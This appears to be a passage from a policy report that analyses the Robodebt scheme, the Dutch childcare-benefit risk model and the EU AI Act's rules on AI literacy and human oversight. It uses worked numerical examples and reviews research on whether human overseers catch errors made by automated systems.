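Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, receives a benefit for the second half and truthfully reports no earnings. If her employer reported that she worked the whole year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

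| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which makes A$6,435. She owes nothing.

Checking the program's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, because her yearly total is correct. A man who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it during his 13 fortnights on benefit, would have the same total and would owe the A$5,850. Only payslips, or an employer's records for each fortnight, can distinguish his case from hers.

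### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), from a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a mismatch used to be only the start of a review. Each year, compliance officers picked about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

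For Robodebt, the department proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many as its officers would have done for the same years. It expected to save A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$1,270 per review. The savings depended on staff doing almost none of the work, so the department told recipients to explain the mismatch themselves online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the yearly total without knowing what the department would do with it, the program averaged the total and raised a debt. The department could then reduce their current benefit, call in debt collectors or take their tax refund.

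This moved the work of checking from the department to the people least able to do it. The letters asked about pay from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Anyone who looked at that figure could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone. The department did not properly evaluate the pilots, and in September 2016 it went from a limited release to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that removing the human element "was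 a key factor in the harm it did".

### What lawyers, officials and ministers knew in 2015

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, reports that the department's lawyers advised it in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation, but the Royal Commission describes the advice as a concern that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff also warned that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

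In February 2015, Human Services officials put the plan to two ministers in a written briefing. They noted that, according to Social Services, it would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they left out averaging and stated that no new law was needed. They also wrote, falsely, that the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's budget committee approved the plan on 25 March.

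Two inquiries gave different accounts of how this happened. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer needed averaging, or no longer needed a new law. It referred six people for further investigation. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour concluded in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one of them, the Human Services manager Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials about averaging.

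But Kilgour also found that some officials were sincerely mistaken. Two of the people who developed the scheme saw no difference in principle between Robodebt and the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Two Social Services officials who had at first insisted on a new law came to share that view before the committee met.

Their mistake was about automation as much as law. A compliance officer who averaged someone's pay after a thorough search had at least looked for better evidence, which made the averaging tolerable. The program applied the same formula whenever a person failed to reply, without doing that search.

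Kilgour cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. Morrison's portfolio had submitted 51 proposals for that budget, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Ministers worked from Department of Finance summaries and usually gave the attached proposals little attention. They relied on department heads to have settled the legal questions. Departments often changed their views while drafting, so it did not stand out that the legal problem had disappeared. Morrison (2026) welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, criticises the investigation for hearing witnesses in private and accepting self-serving accounts.

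The process can be judged separately from whether Morrison acted corruptly. A minister with 51 proposals cannot examine each one, much as an employee with 100 AI outputs cannot check them all, so both need a way to choose which to examine. This proposal was a good one to examine because lawyers had recently said it needed a new law. Kilgour concluded that, with competent, independent legal advice, the committee would very likely have approved the scheme only with a change in the law, if at all. She also attributed Withnell's conduct partly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance of social security law", an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior official to deliver.

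### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

By the end of 2016, Australian newspapers had published many stories about people with false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister in December to explain that averaging produced inaccurate results. According to the Royal Commission, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead attacked the critics in the media and maintained that the system had not changed.

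Some of the department's own staff were worried too. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017. Social Services had meanwhile obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who considered averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no law or court case. Holmes called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

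The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, was examining the scheme at the time. Social Services officials gave him the new advice but withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over and falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process. Kilgour found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. Neither Wilson nor Withnell faces prosecution over these findings, because Kilgour judged that there was not enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

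In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the Robodebt system had many technical problems but that the debts it raised were accurate, given the available information. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful whenever journalists, academics or a Senate committee questioned it. The Ombudsman had relied on the departments' own account, and his report helped keep the scheme going for longer.

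People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove that someone had been overpaid. Human Services disagreed with these decisions. Under its agreement with Social Services, it should have referred them to that department so that the two could consider appealing to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, it corrected the individual cases and went on averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

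One decision did reach Social Services in 2018, and the department asked a law firm for advice. In August, the firm advised in a draft that officials could not determine someone's benefit by averaging. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. A woman took her case to the Federal Court, and in March 2019 government lawyers advised in her case that averaging could not establish a debt. Human Services could have asked the court for a ruling, but it recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case.

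It did, however, seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaged pay was not enough to prove a debt. In November, five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

### What appeals reveal about errors

Counting successful appeals can lead an agency to underestimate or overestimate how often its system is wrong. Suppose a system raises 10,000 debts, of which 3,000 are false. One in 50 people with a false debt appeals, compared with one in 200 people who owe the money, and the tribunal always decides correctly.

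| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False debts among all debts | 3,000 of 10,000 | 30% |
| Debts cancelled on appeal | 60 of 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Appeals that succeed | 60 of 95 | 63% |

The true rate is 30%, but a manager who wants to defend the system can cite the 0.6%, and a critic can cite the 63%. The figures differ because few people appeal and those who do are not typical. To appeal, Robodebt recipients needed confidence and some idea of how the department had calculated the debt, which its notices did not explain. Complaints have the same problem.

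The tribunal's reasons for cancelling debts are more informative than how often it cancelled them. A clerk's typing error affects one debt, but a finding that averaging cannot prove that anyone owes money casts doubt on every debt that rests on averaging. Human Services treated such decisions mostly as single cases to put right, and so wasted the most useful evidence it had.

It could then have estimated the error rate by picking a few hundred averaged debts at random and using its legal powers to get fortnightly pay records from the employers. That would have cost very little compared with the refunds.

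### The refunds and the state of reform in 2026

In 2020, the Australian government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and to write off another A$1.751 billion in debts. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) puts the number of people affected at half a million and the cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

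The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, two of them about automated decisions. In the first, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for such decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process on their websites in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In the second, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

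Other recommendations cover how information is shared. Frontline staff should have better ways to give feedback, and managers should have to respond to it. When officials send a proposal to Cabinet, they should attach any legal advice on whether it needs a new law. If they leave legal advice in draft, they should record why. Social Services should have a system for alerting its head to significant tribunal decisions, and the tribunal's successor should publish them.

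By its own count, the Australian Government received 56 recommendations, and it accepted all of them at least in principle. It has since made more progress on legal advice than on automation. In February 2026, officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had implemented the recommendations on legal advice to Cabinet and on cooperation with the Ombudsman.

Accounts of the planned framework for automated decisions differ. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the government has still not committed to safeguards, while iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* lists a new framework among the government's five AI safety priorities. Both may be fair, since the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public in January 2025 but has not announced when it will publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham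 gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from November.

The independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to speed up reform, as she explains in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November.

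Government agencies have not waited for the law before using automated decision-making tools. Tin Tức describes a report on these tools by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. One example is a program that determines how much home care older people receive. It often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct the result. Polish job counsellors, by contrast, were allowed to change a computer's result, though they rarely did. UTS also warned in June 2026 that a bill on disability support would permit automated decisions with few safeguards.

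### The Dutch risk-scoring model

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much childcare they expect to use, and settles the amount later. From 2013, it used a risk classification model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims, to give each new claim a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand.

Until October 2018, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was income, and Dutch journalists later reported that a low income raised the score. A foreign parent who lives lawfully in the Netherlands can qualify for the benefit, so the authority could have checked residence status without scoring applicants by nationality.

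Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the staff who reviewed high-scoring claims received no information about why the score was high. They therefore had no particular fact to verify and no way of noticing that nationality had contributed. Call screeners in Allegheny County also saw little of what produced a score, but they could compare it with a caller's account of the family, and they often went against high scores.

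Parents often lost their benefit during a review, and those who could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The debts could reach tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they usually refused a payment plan. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes, jobs or marriages.

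The model was only one of the ways families were drawn into the affair. In the case that first drew public attention, people chose the target. Investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used it. The authority demanded full repayment because it read the law strictly, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

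### Dutch warnings and the later inquiries

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated the agency's parents reprehensibly and should compensate them. In August, the National Ombudsman also called for compensation. The authority did not follow Palmen's advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. The parents' complaints reached ministers mainly because a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept asking about them.

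In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the tax authority had broken the law by keeping data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it no longer needed, using nationality in the risk model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two practices discriminatory and imposed a fine of €2.75 million in 2021.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the courts for upholding it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2024, a fuller parliamentary inquiry into the state's approach to fraud again found failures in all three branches of government.

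### Which capacities were missing

Four different capacities could have limited the harm, and the two governments lacked them to different degrees.

| Capacity | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Little needed beyond arithmetic, but nobody properly evaluated the pilots | Needed to question the model's inputs and its unexplained scores |
| Legal knowledge | Present at Social Services, poor in the team that designed the scheme | Present in the tax authority, but courts shared its strict reading for years |
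| Willingness to hear bad news | Weak in 2015, and close to absent from 2017 | Weak, as the response to Palmen's memo suggests |
| Route for complaints to reach those in charge | Existed on paper, but Human Services rarely used it | Worked mainly through a lawyer, parliament and the press |

These capacities do not replace one another. Australian officials had correct legal advice before the scheme began, but it made no difference because they left it out of what they sent to Cabinet. A better route for complaints would not have been enough either, because the welfare council wrote directly to the minister and the government responded by defending the scheme.

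Willingness is also the hardest to supply from outside. The Australian government wanted savings and had promised to be tough on welfare fraud, although the Royal Commission heard evidence that such fraud was minuscule. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher checks after a benefits fraud involving Bulgarian gangs in 2013. In both countries, reporting that the system was wrong also meant reporting that a popular policy would fail.

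### Whether AI literacy at the top would have helped

The Dutch case is a better argument than Robodebt that knowing how AI works would have helped. A manager who knew how risk models learn could have asked how the tax authority had chosen its examples. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and 100 in each group are wrong. Staff check 400 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 40 errors and 10. If the model treats unchecked claims as correct, the first group will look four times as risky, although the two are equally accurate. It isn't clear that this happened in the Netherlands, but someone senior should have asked. The same manager might also have realised that staff cannot review a score without knowing what it is based on.

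AI literacy might have helped even with Robodebt, which did not use AI. The officials who saw no difference between a compliance officer averaging occasionally and a program averaging automatically did not understand what automation changes. A course on automated systems could have taught them to ask which human checks a program removes and what happens to people who do not respond.

The people who recognised the main faults, however, were lawyers, who needed no knowledge of AI to do so. Social Services' lawyers objected to averaging income because the law required fortnightly figures. Palmen objected to how her colleagues had treated parents. Technical training would not have made Withnell or Wilson more honest, and a minister who wants savings can understand a program and still prefer not to hear about its errors. In the Netherlands, a flawless model would have reduced unfair selection,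 but parents would still have had to repay a year's benefit over a small mistake.

If senior officials had known more about AI, they might well have kept nationality out of the Dutch model and given reviewers reasons along with the scores. That knowledge would probably have done less to prevent Robodebt, and very little to end it after 2017, when newspapers had already reported evidence of its errors. This judgement is based on two failures, and no inquiry has compared them with similar schemes run by officials who knew more about AI.

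Ministers did not need to understand the software to ask what the lawyers had advised, how many people had answered the letters in the pilot, why tribunals were cancelling debts or what reviewing staff could see alongside a score. Somebody in each government could have answered such questions, but officials had little reason to volunteer the answers and, in some cases, good reason to hide them. A duty to give written answers before a system starts, and again once appeals come in, would have been harder to evade than a training course.

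## The European Union's rules on AI literacy and human oversight

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, score people for credit or help doctors diagnose disease. Three of its articles cover what people must know and be able to do.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
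|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff |
| 14, human oversight | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system |
| 26, deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support |

In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened Article 4 and postponed the other two.

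### Supporting AI literacy instead of ensuring it

The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, but they must still consider what their staff already know, where staff will use the system and whom it will affect.

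The lawmakers reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

The new wording changes the duty less than it appears to, because "to their best extent" already made the old duty largely one of effort, and the European Commission wrote in *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers* that its AI Office would not impose strict requirements. But the old wording at least let an inspector ask whether staff knew enough, a question an employer can now answer by saying it offered a course. The four-minute Estonian text about ChatGPT would arguably count as a supporting measure, although it did not make students better at judging answers. Neither version of Article 4 requires anyone to test whether training improves judgement.

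National market surveillance authorities were due to start enforcing the article on 3 August 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Cabral (2025) pointed out on the blog EU Law Analysis that the Act set no fine for breaching the article, although the authorities have other powers.

The Omnibus partly changes this by allowing the AI Office to fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, which seems to include Article 4. The Office mainly supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. A hospital or job centre that buys such a system answers to its national authority, and national law determines whether it can be fined.

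### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Paragraph 4, which the Omnibus left unchanged, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* has the full wording.

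(a) Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for faults and unexpected results. Allegheny's screeners did not see the data behind the score, which made this hard.

(b) They must remain aware of automation bias, in which the article includes over-reliance.

(c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. Mistakes can be very basic. For example, Allegheny County's website presents a prediction of foster care as the likelihood of harm.

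(d) They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Polish job counsellors could change a profile too, but hardly ever did.

(e) They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely, for example with a "stop" button. An agency that stops a benefits system needs a way to pay people in the meantime, or its staff will be reluctant to press the button.

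The second ability differs from the others because it is a state of mind. A provider can give overseers an override function but cannot make them stay alert. A warning did not prevent mistakes in the event-planning experiment, and even 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan.

Paragraph 4 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. An organisation that trained its staff only to avoid automation bias could end up with many reviewers like C, who rejects right and wrong outputs alike.

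### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares passers-by with a watch list. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer confirms 40 of them.

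| Reviewers' mistakes | False matches that pass one reviewer | False matches that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 40 | 16 |
| 30 lookalikes fool everyone, the rest unrelated | 40 | about 31 |

In the second row, the two reviewers are little better than one. Close lookalikes are the faces a good face recognition system will confuse, so the second row may better reflect real use. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may also look less carefully. The Act requires separate checks but does not explicitly require that the second reviewer be unaware of the first reviewer's verdict.

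The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border forces are obvious users of such systems. A false match can lead them to detain the wrong person.

### What deployers owe their overseers

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

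The article sets no minimum for any of these and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer can therefore decide how many minutes an overseer gets for each case. Polish job centres could have argued that their counsellors were competent and had the authority to change a profile. An inspector who thought five-minute interviews were too short would have had to rely on the word "support".

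Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. If a system listed in the Act helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, they must tell those people too. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

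A duty to suspend would have been useful in the Robodebt affair, but the AI Act probably wouldn't cover the same scheme in Europe, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, however much harm they do.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. This may be enough to investigate a complaint, but it is often too short to check whether predictions were right. Allegheny's score is supposed to cover the next two years, so an agency would have to keep such scores at least that long to compare them with what happened. The article also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, which a regulator could interpret as more than six months.

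### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before Articles 14 and 26 would have started to apply to many systems. Lawmakers postponed those articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
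| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some older systems may never have to comply. If a provider puts a hiring program on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company could buy a new copy in 2030 without having to comply with Article 26. This gives providers a reason to avoid changing old designs, even though a model can become less accurate as the world changes.

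Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office that introduces a scoring system in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the law requires competent overseers.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explains that an overseer is effective only if all four are met. A recruiter might, for example, oversee a program that shortlists job applicants and marks down those who took parental leave.

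| Condition | Meaning | Example in which only this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to intervene | She notices the problem but cannot change the shortlist |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk | She can change the shortlist but sees only scores, not applications |
| Self-control | Being in charge of one's own actions | She has the applications and the authority, but is too exhausted after a 12-hour shift to concentrate |
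| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | She could find the problem, but accepts every shortlist because her bonus depends on speed |

The Act does most to support causal power. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override and stop the system, and Article 26 requires that they have the authority to do their job. This ability and authority could still be mostly formal, as they were for the Polish counsellors.

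The Act also covers epistemic access, through the abilities to understand and interpret the system and the duties on competence, training and AI literacy. Most of these provisions concern the system, and neither article explicitly requires that overseers have independent evidence about a case, of the kind Allegheny's screeners had.

Self-control gets much less attention, although a generous reading of "support" might include enough staff and reasonable hours. Fitting intentions get almost no attention, because neither article prevents an employer from paying overseers for speed or penalizing them for overriding the system. A law could forbid employers from punishing conscientious overseers, even though it cannot make people conscientious.

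In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know exactly what their role was, where the AI was weak and how they could contribute something of their own. The researchers recorded what the experts experienced and wanted, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors they caught. Still, an employer could appoint competent, trained people with full authority and then give them an oversight job as ineffective and frustrating as this one.

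### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed a broader framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, drawing on discussions at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test is stricter than asking whether overseers have certain abilities, since an organisation could give them all five abilities listed in Article 14 without knowing whether this prevented any harm.

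The framework divides oversight into at least three layers.

| Layer | What people do | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop individual outputs | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient |
| Systemic | Look for patterns across many cases, then change the system or the way people work with it | A designer notices that the model is becoming less accurate and retrains it |
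| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining |

In Allegheny County, the real-time layer worked fairly well because screeners often went against wrong scores. The systemic layer was weaker, since the scores stayed wrong until somebody found the technical fault. In the Robodebt affair, lawyers and tribunal members acted as the compliance layer, but the people running the scheme ignored them. The five abilities in Article 14 mostly concern the person working with the system, while the duties in Article 26 to monitor and suspend it come closer to systemic oversight.

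The researchers also list what can go wrong in each layer. Overseers may lack the right information, or they may overlook or misinterpret it. Even if they recognise a problem, they may lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or no workable intervention may exist. An organisation whose overseers rarely intervene could use this list to find out why, because more training will not help someone who sees the errors but has no time to correct them.

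The framework includes a template for describing who oversees what, and the researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the organisation had two official overseers, and the template revealed a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The two-person rule for biometric matches could create the same problem.

These trials tested whether people could use the template, not whether it prevented harm. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be impossible when many AI agents act together.

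### Professionals advised by fair and unfair AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Germany and Italy. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that treated people unfairly.

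The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which was unfair, as the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent unfair treatment when they used the generic system. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. Improving the system therefore helped more than relying on people to correct it.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed some participants and held workshops with them and with experts. The interviews suggest that organisational norms influenced the decisions. Participants put their company's interests before fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, part of the problem was a lack of fitting intentions. A recruiter who believes her employer wants a certain kind of candidate may regard an unfair recommendation as a good one. The interviews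 are weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign people to companies with different norms.

The professionals may also have had little chance of noticing the unfairness. Suppose a program compares pairs of equally qualified applicants, one man and one woman, and picks the man 60% of the time. A recruiter who sees ten pairs will typically see six men chosen. But a fair program would choose six or more men out of ten about 38% of the time, so the recruiter has no good reason to suspect bias. Someone who sees 1,000 pairs can be almost certain that the program is biased.

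Finding this kind of unfairness is therefore mostly a job for the systemic layer. The Omnibus makes this somewhat easier. Organisations sometimes need to know people's ethnic origin or health to find out whether a system treats them unfairly, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a lets deployers use it to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they protect the data, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

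### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argued that rules like these may do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms as long as people oversee them.
2. This protects the public only if the overseers can recognise bad advice and correct it.
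3. Research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore offer little protection, but they make flawed systems look safe enough to use.
5. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm to the overseer.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and most of the experiments with wrong advice support it. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* overstates the case when it claims that there is no evidence that oversight works, since Allegheny's screeners compensated well for scores that were too low. People often fail as overseers in the conditions they are given, but this does not prove that they would fail in better ones.

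Evidence of how officials think, which the fourth premise requires, is harder to find. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Both sources make the premise plausible, but neither shows how often an agency adopts a bad system because a person will oversee it.

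The AI Act handles blame better than Green's argument might suggest. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers, so a regulator would pursue the hospital or agency rather than the employee who missed an error. However, that employee can still be disciplined by her employer or named in a newspaper.

Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

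The AI Act's nearest equivalent is Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe their oversight measures but do not have to test them or get public approval. The AI Office is to provide a questionnaire for the assessment. If it included questions on how many planted errors the overseers had caught and how many correct outputs they had rejected, the assessment would come closer to what Green proposes.

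### Testing overseers before a system starts

A test like this needs a realistic error rate. Suppose a benefits agency tests its staff on 200 past cases in which 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong. The staff reject 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Each decision is a yes or a no, so rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects it and rejecting a right one creates a mistake. Once the system is in use, only 5% of its recommendations are wrong.

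| In 200 cases | Test, 20% wrong | Real use, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 10 |
| Corrected by staff | 24 | 6 |
| Mistakes added by staff | 16 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 32 | 23 |

In the test, the staff reduce the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 32, but the same behaviour raises it from 10 to 23 in real use. At these rejection rates, oversight reduces mistakes only if more than about one in seven recommendations is wrong.

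The agency might still want the reviews if the errors they catch are much worse than the ones they add. For example, wrongly accusing a family of fraud may do far more damage than paying a benefit in error. But the agency should make that choice knowingly rather than assume that reviews always help.

A defender of the Act could reply to Green that such tests go out of date as staff leave and providers update their models, and that people who know they are being tested may be unusually careful. An agency would therefore have to repeat the test, ideally with cases that staff cannot distinguish from their normal work.

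The people in institutions can fail just as individual overseers can, and the officials behind Robodebt did. A duty to justify a system in advance works only if someone outside the agency, such as a court, a parliament or an independent auditor, can challenge the justification.

A more practical objection is that strict tests could block systems that would improve on current decisions. Caseworkers without an algorithm make mistakes too, and in one field experiment a risk score reduced racial disparities in child protection. Green's proposal can meet this objection if the agency compares staff who have the system with staff who do not. The comparison would take time and money, but much less than repaying hundreds of thousands of people.

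None of these replies argues that appointing an overseer is enough. Green's strongest point holds even if people can oversee some systems well, because an agency still needs evidence that its own staff can oversee the specific system in question.

### When a score decides in practice

If the law restricts only fully automated decisions, an organisation may be able to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency.

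A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but the agency explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

With some exceptions, EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, applicants would have had little protection, because the bank did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the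 score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

This answers part of Green's objection. Having a person sign off on the final decision does not necessarily exempt the organisation that produced the score from the rules on automated decisions. But the Court gave no figure for how strongly that person has to draw on the score. A very low override rate, like the one in Poland, might be evidence that people draw strongly on a score, but it would not prove it.

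The ruling also applies more broadly than the AI Act in one respect, because data protection law covers automated decisions about people whether or not the program counts as AI. A European agency that averaged people's pay and automatically sent them debt notices could fall outside the AI Act, but it would still have to show that national law allowed such decisions and gave people suitable safeguards.

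## Outside auditors and evaluators for boards and governments

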